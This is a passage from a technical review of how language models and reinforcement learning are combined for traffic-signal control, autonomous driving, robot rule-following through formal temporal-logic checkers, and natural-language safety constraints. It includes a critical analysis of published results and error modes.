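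Those percentages are small, but the delay affects many people, which "less than 1%" does not convey. At the recorded rate, about 2,900 vehicles would reach the Hong Kong junction in ten minutes, and an extra 1.7 seconds each adds up to about 84 vehicle-minutes. Around six of those vehicles would be emergency vehicles, each saving about 20 seconds. A city might well accept that trade-off.

The averages for emergency vehicles also come from very few trips. The full half hour had 22 emergency vehicles at Songdo, 17 in Hong Kong and 7 at Massy, so the ten-minute tests probably had about seven, six and two.

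Without the RL policy, the language models did badly at ordinary traffic. Average travel time was 21% longer than VLMLight's at Songdo, 33% longer at Massy and 57% longer in Hong Kong. They shortened emergency trips compared with RL, though in Hong Kong emergency vehicles spent slightly longer standing still (5.86 seconds). This is decent evidence for leaving routine traffic to the learned controller. The results lack a comparison with VLMLight's own RL policy running alone, which would show how much of the difference comes from the language models and how much from the different underlying policy.

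### Removing the agents

Wang and colleagues also ran the Songdo test with some of the reasoning agents removed:

| Agents in use | Emergency travel time (s) | Emergency wait (s) | Decision time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 58.93 | 9.03 | 7.10 |
| Phase summary and planner | 49.96 | 8.12 | 10.97 |
| All three | 48.88 | 7.48 | 11.48 |

The phase summary matters most. Without it, the planner has to work out which phase serves a vehicle that the VLM saw on, for example, the northern approach, and emergency trips take about nine seconds longer. The checker adds little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the planner rarely choosing an unavailable phase. The checker's effect may be even smaller than the table suggests, because the main results give the full system's emergency travel time as 49.88 seconds. If that figure is right, the checker saved less than a tenth of a second per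 trip.

These results suggest that the reasoning agents may not need to be LLMs. The system already holds a list of which lanes each phase serves, so once the VLM has identified an ambulance and its lane, a simple program could look up the phase instantly and without mistakes. At Songdo, that would save the 5.6 seconds that the three agents take. The LLMs might be worth the delay when two emergency vehicles arrive from conflicting directions, or when a crash blocks a lane, but the published cases involve a single emergency vehicle and a clear road. The system would still need the VLM to recognise the ambulance in the picture.

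### How errors get through

Everything after the first step depends on the VLM's text. If the VLM leaves out an ambulance, the LLM that chooses the controller receives a description of a routine scene and hands control to the RL policy, which has no input that could reveal the mistake. The checking agent doesn't run in that case. The system can catch the mistake only from the next set of images, and a lorry that hides the ambulance in one set may well hide it in the next.

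The instruction to report only clearly visible vehicles is a sensible way to stop a VLM from reporting ambulances that aren't there. It also makes the VLM more likely to miss real ones, which is a drawback when a miss is the more serious error.

Emergency travel time depends much more on the size of the VLM used in this first step than on the size of the LLM that chooses the controller. When Wang and colleagues replaced the VLM with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version about a quarter of the size, emergency travel time rose from 49.9 to 76.1 seconds at Songdo, from 13.5 to 30.3 in Hong Kong and from 45.4 to 62.6 at Massy. The times at Songdo and Massy are worse than those of the best RL controllers, which give ambulances no special treatment. Shrinking the LLM from 72 to 7 billion parameters changed emergency travel time by less than 1.5 seconds at any site.

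They think the smaller VLM probably failed to recognise emergency vehicles. Misses alone don't seem to explain the Songdo figure, though. If the VLM catches a share $h$ of emergency vehicles, and a miss simply leaves the vehicle with the RL policy, the average trip should take

$$T=h\,T_{\text{caught}}+(1-h)\,T_{\text{RL}}$$

With about 50 seconds for a vehicle the VLM catches and 70 for one it misses, $T$ has to lie between 50 and 70 whatever the value of $h$, but the measured value is 76. Either VLMLight's own RL policy is worse than the best ones in the comparison, or the smaller VLM added delay in some way other than missing vehicles. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have mistaken ordinary vehicles for special ones, so that the system gave them green lights they didn't need. The rise in average travel time for all vehicles at Songdo, from 87.1 to 92.7 seconds, is consistent with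 this.

Most calls to the reasoning agents could be unnecessary even if the VLM has a low false-alarm rate, because emergency vehicles are rare. They made up 22 of about 13,400 vehicles at Songdo, and the base-rate calculation for iLLM-TSC applies here too. Each unnecessary call takes time and replaces the RL policy with agents that are worse at moving traffic. If the VLM describes an ambulance that isn't there, the agents also give it priority, since they work from the same description.

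In the third kind of error, the VLM and the choice of controller are both right, but the planner picks the wrong phase. If that phase is available, the checker approves it and it goes straight to the signal. As in iLLM-TSC, crossing traffic never gets a green light at the same time, but the ambulance may wait at a red light. Wang and colleagues don't report how often any of these three errors occurred. Their simulator had no pedestrians, bicycles, or variation in weather and lighting, which made the VLM's task fairly easy.

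In *ReasonLight*, a follow-up from the same group, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go back to having a model review every decision. The RL policy always proposes a phase, and a multimodal model keeps or changes it after considering the camera images, a text summary of the roadside sensors and the traffic rules. They argue that images alone are a poor basis for control because VLMs miscount vehicles and misjudge queues in complex scenes. Emergency vehicles waited up to 88.7% less than under the RL policy alone, a comparison that VLMLight lacked. The fallback is still limited, because the system returns to the RL policy's choice only when the model names an unavailable phase.

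Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *VLALight*, go the other way and drop the separate controllers. A single model watches the video and decides for itself whether to answer at once or to reason first. Its first lessons in when to do which come from queue lengths. If the longest queue leads the next by at least five vehicles, the training example says to answer at once. RL then refines the choice with a reward for local traffic, network traffic and correct formatting, minus a cost for reasoning that rises with the number of tokens $n$ (the word fragments the model writes):

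$$\kappa=\alpha\left[1-e^{-n/\tau}\right]$$

$\alpha$ is the largest possible penalty, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the penalty approaches it. No term concerns emergency vehicles. The model learns to reason more when traffic is complicated, which is useful, but it has no incentive to do so for an ambulance on an otherwise simple road. VLMLight's prompt at least lists special vehicles as a reason to deliberate.

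### Why eleven seconds is tolerable at a junction

VLMLight's average decision time was longest at Songdo, at 11.48 seconds on a machine with five A100 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues compare this with a 13-second buffer, made up of a 10-second minimum green and a 3-second yellow. The system can work out the next phase while the current one runs.

The buffer is slightly generous. A signal turns yellow only when it is about to change, so if the options include keeping the current green, the decision must arrive within the first 10 seconds. It does at Hong Kong and Massy. At Songdo the green would run about a second and a half over its minimum, which hardly matters.

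The RL policy itself is fast, but even for routine decisions the VLM and the LLM have to run before it may act. At Songdo, those two steps take 5.9 seconds.

A delay like this also means the decision relies on an old picture. If the system takes new images every 13 seconds, an ambulance that comes into view just after one set has to wait for the next set and then for the decision, so the signal can take up to about 24 seconds to respond. Cameras that see far up the road reduce this problem. *CoLLMLight* (2026), a system of cooperating LLM agents for whole networks of signals, runs its reasoning in the background so that the signals don't have to wait for it. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an LLM signal controller that is already in use on real roads, where it manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day.

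Slow reasoning works at a junction because doing nothing for a few seconds is safe. The current phase stays green, its movements don't conflict, and the worst outcome is a longer queue. A moving car has no equivalent safe way to wait. At 13.9 metres per second, the speed limit in Wang and colleagues' simulations, it travels 160 metres in 11.48 seconds. A driving system from 2026, described at the end of this section, treats a predicted collision less than 1.5 seconds away as an emergency and begins to act cautiously at 5 seconds. Even VLMLight's quick route to the RL policy would take longer than that.

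### Written guidance for emergencies

VLMLight assumes that an LLM should take over in an emergency. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control*, are concerned that LLMs are prone to hallucinate in emergencies, and that the resulting decisions can delay the vehicles they should help. They give this as the reason for their system, REG-TSC, but do not measure how often it happens. If they are right, VLMLight hands control to LLMs in situations where LLMs are unreliable.

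Their remedy is to have the LLM consult written advice, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Beforehand, GPT-4o mini reads a collection of past emergencies. Each record contains the state of the junction, the emergency vehicle's position, the phase that an expert strategy chose and what happened next. From these the model writes short pieces of guidance, each with a situation, a recommended action and the intended effect. When an emergency arises, GPT-4o mini writes a query describing it. A separate program turns the query and every piece of guidance into vectors, $q$ and $g$, and retrieves the guidance with the highest cosine similarity:

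$$\mathrm{sim}(q,g)=\frac{q\cdot g}{|q|\,|g|}$$

The guidance then goes into the prompt of the LLM that controls the signal, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Li and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. In their example, an ambulance is 276.8 metres from the stop line and moving at 17.4 metres per second, with five cars queuing in its lane. The retrieved advice is to select the phase for that lane promptly so that the queue clears. The LLM calculates that the ambulance will arrive in 15.9 seconds and selects phase 4. The case is easy because phase 4 also has the longest queue and would have been a natural choice without the ambulance.

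REG-TSC has a more reliable way than VLMLight of deciding when to reason in depth. It does so whenever an emergency vehicle is at the junction or has the junction on its planned route. The system receives the vehicle's route, position and speed as data, so no VLM has to spot it. This only works for vehicles that share their route. An ambulance service could arrange that, but a camera-based system wouldn't need it. REG-TSC has no RL policy for routine traffic. The same LLM controls the signal throughout and reasons more briefly when there is no emergency.

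Li and colleagues tested REG-TSC on six traffic datasets from networks of 17 to 177 junctions, normally with six emergency vehicles per run. Without the emergency framework, emergency vehicles waited 86% longer on average. More than half of that average comes from one dataset, where the wait rose from 28.8 to 110.8 seconds. In three of the other five, the increase was about 15%. Removing the framework took away both the retrieved guidance and the longer reasoning, so the benefit could come from either. On one dataset, emergency vehicles waited less under PressLight, an RL controller that uses no LLM, than under REG-TSC (118 seconds against 127).

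The LLM can also ignore or misapply retrieved advice, and the closest match may be a poor one. It is unclear whether the guidance reduces hallucination, because waiting times don't measure that. A direct test would count the false statements in the LLM's reasoning with and without the guidance.

### An orchestrator for driving

A self-driving car may also need to choose between controllers, and much faster than a traffic signal does. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) presents an orchestrator that coordinates rule-based and RL controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator. Despite the title, no LLM runs while the car is driving, because it would add delay and might hallucinate.

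The LLMs are used beforehand. Claude generated more than a thousand driving rules, and the researchers kept about 100 that CARLA could carry out, such as slowing down in heavy rain or when the car can't see cross traffic. GPT-5.2 read summaries of training runs and recommended changes to the reward for the RL policy that steers through curves. A person approved each change before retraining.

On the road, four coded modules covering safety, situation, planning and comfort each recommend an action. An arbiter weights each recommendation by

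$$w=w_{\text{base}}\times m_{\text{ASIL}}\times c\times b$$

where $m_{\text{ASIL}}$ reflects the module's rank on the car industry's scale of safety integrity, $c$ is its confidence and $b$ is a bonus of 1.3 for the winner of a conflict. With equal confidence and no bonus, safety has a weight of 5.0 and the other three together have 4.49, so they can't outvote it. If the safety or situation module is confident that the car should stop, the car stops regardless of the weights.

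Besides applying written rules, the safety module computes an overall risk score. A red light adds 0.15 to it and an intersection adds 0.1. Operation stays "normal" up to a score of 0.4, so a red light at an empty intersection isn't enough to change it. Stopping there depends on the separate red-light rule and on the camera software recognising the light.

The published results are for steering. After three rounds of GPT-5.2's advice, the median lane error over the last 200 training episodes was about 20% lower than with the original reward, and the car spent more time in curves without failing (a median of 160 steps, up from 113). The first round had made performance worse, because the penalties for jerky steering outweighed the rest of the reward and the car made less progress. Since this happened in training, the researchers could see the problem and correct it before the next version.

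Azarafza and colleagues show individual examples of the car slowing or stopping as the rules require, but they do not report how often it obeyed any of the 100 rules or how it drove without them. The design does make the LLM's mistakes more likely to be caught, because a person can read a bad rule before the car uses it. But if the car needs a rule that nobody wrote, no LLM is running that could supply it.

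## Rules translated into logic and enforced by a formal checker

The driving orchestrator in the previous section used LLMs only before the car set off, and ordinary code applied the rules on the road. In a stricter version, an LLM translates a written rule into a logical formula once. A program with no LLM in it then checks every proposed action against the formula and blocks any that would violate it.

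RL researchers call such a program a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a shield keeps an agent safe while it explores. A penalty works only after a violation. But shields take some work to install. The paper reports only one available tool that builds them for environments involving chance, and before the paper introduced a Python interface, users had to fit that tool's output into their training software by hand.

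### A rule about a room

Take the rule "do not enter room B until it has been inspected", and suppose that a camera can inspect the room from outside. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about a sequence of steps. Its building blocks are propositions, which are true or false at each step. Here $b$ means that the robot is in room B, and $i$ means that the inspection of room B is complete. LTL combines propositions using "not" ($\neg$), "and", "or" and a few operators for time, such as $\mathbf{G}$ (always), $\mathbf{F}$ (at some point) and $\mathbf{U}$ (until). The rule becomes

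$$\neg b\ \ \mathbf{W}\ \ i$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ is "weak until": $b$ has to stay false until $i$ becomes true, and if $i$ never becomes true, $b$ has to stay false for ever. The ordinary until, $\mathbf{U}$, would also require the inspection to happen eventually, which the rule does not.

Standard software turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of the part of the past that matters. This one has three states:

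| Current state | If the inspection is complete | If the robot is in B and the inspection is not complete | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Cleared | Violated | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Before the robot acts, the checker predicts the next state of the world, works out which propositions would be true there, and looks up where the automaton would go. Suppose the robot is at the door of room B and the automaton is in "waiting". Going through the door would make $b$ true while $i$ is false, so the checker blocks it. Staying put or turning away is fine. Once the inspection is complete, the automaton moves to "cleared" and the checker never blocks the door again. In symbols, with the world in state $s$ and the automaton in state $q$, the permitted actions are

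$$A_{\text{ok}}(s,q)=\{\,a:\ \delta(q,L(s'))\neq \text{Violated for every } s' \text{ that } a \text{ can lead to}\,\}$$

where $L(s')$ is the set of propositions true in $s'$ and $\delta$ is the table above. Looking one step ahead is enough for a robot that can stop at a door. A ship or a fast car needs a shield that also blocks actions after which a violation is unavoidable.

Suppose the LLM translates the rule as "inspect room B at some point", $\mathbf{F}\,i$. This looks plausible because it has the right room and the right inspection. The robot enters the room at step 2, and the inspection finishes at step 9. The formula is true of this run, so the checker reports full compliance, although the robot broke the real rule at step 2. The checker could never have blocked anything, because the automaton for $\mathbf{F}\,i$ has no "violated" state: the inspection might always still happen later.

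### A person who checks each formula

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) proposes this arrangement for household robots. The robots are controlled by GPT-4 rather than an RL policy, but the checker examines only actions, so it would work much the same way for either.

GPT-4 picks out the phrases in each rule that name objects or places, a program matches these to a fixed list, and GPT-4 translates the rest into linear temporal logic (LTL). An expert then checks the formula. The software joins all the approved formulas with "and" and builds one automaton. If the robot proposes a forbidden action, the checker blocks it, and GPT-4 explains which rule it would have broken so that the robot can plan again. In one example, the robot has to put a book on a shelf, and a rule forbids going to the bedside table before the bookshelf. The robot proposes going to the table, the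 checker blocks this, and the robot goes to the bookshelf instead. Later the robot tries to finish, and the checker blocks this too because another rule requires the robot to put some mail on the office table.

Yang and colleagues ran 20 household tasks in a simulator, with one to five rules at a time. The "four rooms" tests used rules about the order of visits, such as not going to the kitchen before the bathroom. These rules have the same form as the inspection rule. The other tests also involved objects.

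| Arrangement | Safe, four rooms | Task done, four rooms | Safe, objects | Task done, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot not told the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the robot's prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Checker, unreviewed translations | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Checker, expert-reviewed translations | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Translation errors account for the difference between the last two rows. Some made the checker too loose, which lowered the safety rate. Others probably made it too strict, so it blocked actions the task needed. An error that makes the checker too strict is easier to find, because somebody will notice that the robot can't do its job.

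One of the examples in GPT-4's translation prompt appears to contain an error of this kind. It translates "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" into a formula that forbids picking up A until the robot has been to B. That formula would allow the robot to go to B without A, which the original rule forbids. The next example in the prompt has the order right. The mistake may have contributed to the errors in the four-room tests.

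Yang and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. But some formulas are still hard to read. For example, a limit of three visits to the hallway becomes a long chain of nested "until" and "at some point" operators.

They also tested the checker on a real robot, with up to ten rules per task. The robot acted safely in every run, compared with 34% of runs when the rules were only in the prompt. Experts had checked the formulas used in these runs, and the researchers assumed no translation errors or mechanical failures. In the simulator, the software supplied the true position and condition of every object. The 100% figures therefore show that the checker works when both the formula and the facts are right.

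### How often an LLM translates a rule correctly

Published accuracy figures vary widely because the tests differ in difficulty. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports exact matches about 95% of the time on three academic test sets with short, regular formulas.

Real requirements are harder to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six LLMs each translate 15 sentences from real software documents five times, then judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. If errors were independent, an LLM that is right 83% of the time would get all five rules in a set right only 39% of the time.

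Of the roughly 115 wrong formulas, 23 could be true even when the system was violating the requirement. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. GPT-5 mini's version amounted to "whenever neither condition holds, the override is permitted". That is correct, but it omits the prohibition on the override when either condition holds, just as "inspect room B at some point" omitted a prohibition. Another requirement stated that only the person who started a call may talk and that everyone else may only listen. The models often translated only one half of it.

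The models also sometimes structured their formulas differently when translating the same sentence again. Two attempts by GPT-5.2 had the same structure only 37% of the time, although some of the differing formulas meant the same thing. This inconsistency matters less than it would for an LLM that reviews every action, because the rule needs to be translated only once.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, with 5,900 sentences derived from 1,475 formulas. They counted a translation as correct if software could show that it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, translating 68% of sentences correctly without examples in its prompt and 69% with them. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English sentence made little difference.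 When the model also had to connect the words to coloured regions on a robot's map, it was right 48% of the time.

These formulas were randomly generated, with up to nine time operators nested inside one another, and few safety rules are that complicated. Some errors also came from the English sentences, most of which LLMs had paraphrased. After people reviewed the sentences that every model got wrong, they rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which alone raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points. Newer models probably do better than those in these two tests, but an engineer would still want to check a rule that guards something dangerous.

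The formal half of Bayat and colleagues' system was far more reliable. It builds a whole controller from the formula instead of filtering the actions of an existing one. It found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements that it could handle, and every controller it found satisfied its formula.

Checking a formula's grammar does little to catch a wrong translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricted Mistral-7B, a small open model, to grammatical output and gave it similar examples. The share of grammatical formulas rose from 10% to 93%, but in the same setup only 38.5% had the right meaning.

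Bayat and colleagues built a more useful check into their system: it translates the formula back into English with fixed templates and asks the user to confirm it. A user who asked for a ban on entering room B and then reads "eventually, the inspection of room B is complete" has a fair chance of noticing the problem without knowing any logic. The researchers have not yet measured how often users catch such errors.

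### A list of forbidden things

Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) apply a simpler kind of translation to an RL agent in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested their system, LLM-SOARL, in Office World, a grid where the agent fetches coffee and mail and delivers them to an office, and in the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

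In this system, a planner works out a sequence of skills that should earn a high reward, RL teaches the agent each skill, and an LLM labels the skills so that the agent can reuse them. For instance, the LLM labels a skill that changes the situation from "has coffee" to "coffee delivered" as going from the coffee to the office. The agent can then use that skill in a later task with the same step without learning it again.

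The third part deals with rules. Given the instruction "We need to be careful not to bump into any plants and printer", the LLM extracts a list of forbidden things, plants and printers. A program looks up the propositions for these and puts them in a set $P_b$. After each step it checks whether any of them has become true:

$$L(s_{t+1})\cap P_b\neq\emptyset$$

If so, a reward machine (an automaton whose state determines the reward) moves to a "broken" state, the agent receives a penalty, and the episode ends.

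The checker evaluates the state after the action, when the agent has already hit the plant, although Yao and colleagues describe this as strict, real-time enforcement. The published algorithm is not a shield because it never blocks an action, though a small part of the remembered reward or penalty serves as a prediction while the agent explores.

The translation is also much less expressive than LTL. A list of forbidden things amounts to the formula $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{plant}\lor\text{printer})$, meaning "never touch a plant or a printer". Such a list can't express "until", so the closest it could get to the inspection rule would be to ban room B permanently.

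The experiments tracked rule violations over time. In Office World, the total number of violations levelled off in all three experiments, and an agent that had first learned the two simpler delivery tasks committed fewer than one that started from scratch. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Yao and colleagues added a blue stone to the room and the instruction "Do not touch the stone". Violations became more frequent over the first 700,000 samples, but by 1.5 million the agent had stopped committing new ones and was still completing the task. This is a success for a learned rule, although the agent broke the rule many times before it learned to comply.

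The LLM's contribution is less clear. The main baseline is SORL, an earlier system with a similar planner and no LLM. LLM-SOARL learns faster than SORL, but Yao and colleagues don't compare the two systems' violations. They also don't compare the LLM's list with a handwritten one, although writing "plant, printer" by hand would produce the same penalties, and they don't count how often the LLM extracted the right things.

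The researchers also handled grounding in advance by giving the program a way to tell which propositions were true. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the paper lists five propositions, four for the agent's location and one for the key. None concerns the stone, so the researchers must have added another before the instruction could have any effect.

### Ships that provably follow the rules

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) describes a system with no LLM, in which people write the formulas for a formal checker. Its RL agent steers a container ship under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGS).

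The rules distinguish three kinds of encounter: head-on, crossing and overtaking. A ship that has to give way must change course clearly, and a ship with priority must hold its course and speed. In temporal logic, the second duty is

$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{keep}\rightarrow(\text{no turning}\ \mathbf{U}\ \neg\text{keep})\bigr)$$

where "keep" is true while the ship has priority. An automaton-like statechart tracks which rule applies. In a give-way encounter, the program searches for manoeuvres that turn the right way and leave the ship off a collision course, and the policy can choose only from those. With priority, the only permitted action is to carry on. If a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over.

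Krasowski and Althoff prove that the statechart applies the formal rules with the correct priorities, and that an agent complies with those rules if it chooses only from the permitted actions. The proofs assume an open sea without fixed obstacles or special traffic zones, exactly two powered ships, an accurate model of the agent's own ship, and error-free observation of the other ship. They also assume that no rule applies at the start. Krasowski and Althoff do not prove that collisions are impossible, or that their settings always leave the ship a permitted action.

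The agents trained with PPO on 1,400 artificial encounters and were tested on 600 others. Some agents' rewards also included a term for the sea rules. The violation count includes every time step on which a ship with priority failed to hold its course, so one encounter can add several violations.

| Training | Checker in the test | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
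| Ordinary reward | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Sea rules in the reward | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Ordinary reward | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Sea rules in the reward | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| With the checker | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

Putting the rules in the reward reduced violations only slightly, while the checker eliminated them. But adding the checker to an agent that had trained without it roughly halved the agent's success rate, probably because it forced the ship into situations that were rare in the agent's training. In 49 easier encounters from real traffic records, adding the checker after training lowered the success rate by at most about five percentage points. For hard cases, it seems much better to train with the checker in place.

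### Numbers that the law leaves out

Krasowski and Althoff had to decide what the rules meant before anyone could prove compliance. A ship that gives way must turn enough for others to notice, and they set this minimum at 20 degrees. A ship holds its course if it turns less than 10 degrees. An encounter is head-on if the ships are within 5 degrees of directly facing each other. This 5-degree threshold affects what the law requires, because both ships must turn right in a head-on encounter, while one must hold its course in a crossing.

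The rules require a ship in an emergency to act to minimise the risk of collision, but do not define what this means, so the researchers could not formally verify compliance. They instead designed sensible emergency manoeuvres and saw no collisions in their tests.

The rules also don't settle some encounters between three or more ships, where one ship may have to hold its course for another and turn away from a third, so the proof covers only two ships. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, put the rules in the reward, which let them train an agent for any number of ships. They tested it on 18 standard multi-ship problems. The agent handles cases that the proof excludes, but it isn't guaranteed to follow the rules.

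An LLM that translated the sea rules would face the same decisions, and might make them without reporting them. It could write "20 degrees" or "30 degrees", and both formulas would look equally official. Human experts also make mistakes: Krasowski and Althoff write that an emergency is over only when the ships are more than a minimum distance apart, but their printed formula requires them to be no more than that distance apart. This is probably a misprint, but in a running checker it could end the emergency manoeuvre too early.

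### What gets past the checker

A formal checker eliminates inconsistent decisions, because an automaton always gives the same answer in the same situation. An LLM that reviews each action may allow a robot into room B one day and stop it the next under identical conditions.

The price is that a wrong translation is equally consistent. If an LLM reviewer misses one violation in twenty, the other nineteen still get caught, but a checker that enforces $\mathbf{F}\,i$ misses them all. Wrong grounding has a similar effect. If a sensor marks room B as inspected when the inspection was of room C, the automaton moves to "cleared" and lets the robot in, even though the formula is perfect. And if nobody has written a rule about, say, entering a room where someone is asleep, the checker has no objection to it. (Researchers also use formal traffic rules as a reward, and logic-based supervisors for moral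 norms, which later sections discuss.)

A wrong translation is the easiest of these errors to find in advance. Someone who knows the rule but not formal logic can label a few short sequences of events as allowed or forbidden. For example, "Enter room B, then inspect it" should be forbidden, but the formula $\mathbf{F}\,i$ accepts it, so testing the formula on this sequence would reveal the mistake before the robot moved. Finding a grounding error requires tests with the real sensors, in rooms where somebody knows the right answer.

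## Written safety constraints turned into a cost during training

The formal checkers in the previous section require someone to translate the rule into logic first. Another line of research gives the written rule directly to a trained model, which estimates at each step whether the agent has just broken it. That estimate becomes the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. The method doesn't block actions that break the rule, so compliance depends on what the agent learns.

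Take the rule "do not touch lava after walking on grass". Written by hand, the cost at step $t$ is

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent is on lava at step } t \text{ and was on grass at an earlier step}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that crosses floor, grass, floor and lava gets the costs 0, 0, 0, 1. If it crosses the lava before the grass, it gets only zeros. A programmer could quickly write this cost function, using one variable to record whether the agent has crossed grass. The researchers want a user to be able to add a rule by typing it, without anyone having to write a new function.

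### A map of forbidden squares

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld, a test for this approach. In its grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key while avoiding lava, water or grass. Crowd workers wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some rules limit how many times the agent may visit a hazard, others set a minimum distance from it, and others depend on the order of events.

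POLCO has two parts, an interpreter and a policy. The interpreter reads the rule and the agent's view of the 7 × 7 squares around it. It predicts how many visits the rule permits and outputs a mask, a grid of ones and zeros in which the ones mark forbidden squares. For rules about order, the interpreter also has a memory. If a rule forbids lava after grass, for example, the lava squares can change from 0 to 1 once the agent has walked on grass. The policy receives the mask along with the view and chooses a move.

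The interpreter trains first, on trajectories from a random policy, and learns from the true constraint violations. The policy then trains on the costs the interpreter predicts. Yang and colleagues kept the stages separate because training both at once risks optimising the policy against inaccurate predictions, a problem they saw in their experiments.

For the test, Yang and colleagues changed the reward so that the agent lost points for picking up the key, and they used 197 rule texts that the agent had never seen. The new texts expressed the same kinds of constraint as the old ones, so this tested how the agent handled new wording. POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The researchers say its performance still left a lot of room for improvement.

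### Comparing the rule with a description of the scene

POLCO's interpreter needs true violation labels, which means that somebody has already written the cost function for the training rules. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed that requirement. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 shortens the rule to its essential meaning.
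2. A small language model of the BERT family, which turns text into vectors, converts the shortened rule into a vector $h_c$.
3. A program describes the agent's current observation and action in words, using fixed templates, and the same small model converts the description into a vector $h_o$.
4. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold, the predicted cost is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

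Before the agent is trained, the small model is fine-tuned on pairs of rules so that rules forbidding the same thing have similar vectors. The policy is trained with PPO. It takes $h_c$ as an input and learns from the predicted costs.

Lou and colleagues tested the method on two grid layouts and on a robot that drives to a goal among 8, 16 or 24 hazards, with 20 rules for each environment. They compared it with ordinary PPO, which ignores the rules, and with two constrained algorithms that received the true costs, PPO-Lagrangian and (for the robot only) CPO. The new method learned policies roughly as safe as those trained on true costs, and safer in some tasks. They think this is because false alarms made the agent more cautious. In the randomly scattered grid, the detector caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. Without fine-tuning, it caught 86.6% of violations.

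In a layout with one narrow safe path through lava, the shortening step cut average violations per episode from 6.8 to 3.2, with similar reward. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule produced worse policies than the similarity test did. Both models are several generations old, though, and a current one would probably judge such simple descriptions much better.

Similarity is an odd measure of violation because it mostly reflects whether two sentences share a topic. "Do not touch lava" resembles "the agent is beside lava" almost as much as it resembles "the agent is on lava", which would explain some of the false alarms. A duty such as "stay on the grass" could be scored even less accurately, since the description most similar to it is of an agent obeying it. The shortening step might rephrase the duty as a prohibition, but the experiments concerned things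 to avoid, not duties.

The template program also does the grounding. Once it has written that the agent is on lava, the only remaining question is whether the rule forbids lava. Answering it still takes some understanding when the rule is worded indirectly, but a programmer could do so once per rule instead of once per step.

Because the detector compares the rule with one moment at a time, it has no way to represent "after walking on grass".

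### Judging the whole trajectory

*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), which compares the rule with everything the agent has done so far. A transformer converts the sequence of states and actions up to step $t$ into a vector $H_t$, and BERT converts the rule $y$ into a vector $L$. If the two vectors are similar enough, the system reports a violation.

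The training data came from a random policy. A program analysed each run and used templates to write rules that the run had broken. Training then pursued three aims at once:

- A run's vector should be close to the rules it broke and far from the others.
- Within a run, the vector should match the rule at the step where the violation happens and at no earlier step.
- The costs of the earlier steps should add up to a total that the system predicts from the rule's text.

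The third aim spreads the blame. If the cost is 1 at the final step and 0 everywhere else, the agent gets little help in working out that walking on the grass was what made the lava forbidden. TTCT therefore gives a small cost to earlier steps as well:

$$\hat c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(H_t,L)\ge\beta\\[2pt] \sigma\bigl(F(e_tH_t,\,L)\bigr) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is the threshold for reporting a violation, $e_t$ is a weight that grows with the similarity, $F$ is a small trained network, and $\sigma$ maps the output of $F$ to between 0 and 1. The system gets no labels showing which steps are to blame, but in one example it assigned costs sensibly. The rule was "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", and the agent crossed some grass, then lava, then grass again. TTCT did not flag the first grass, gave the lava steps a fairly large cost, added small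 and rising costs as the agent approached the grass again, and reported a violation when it got there.

During policy training, a frozen copy of the two networks supplies the costs. A second copy keeps learning and gives the policy a memory of its history, which it needs to determine whether the lava is currently forbidden.

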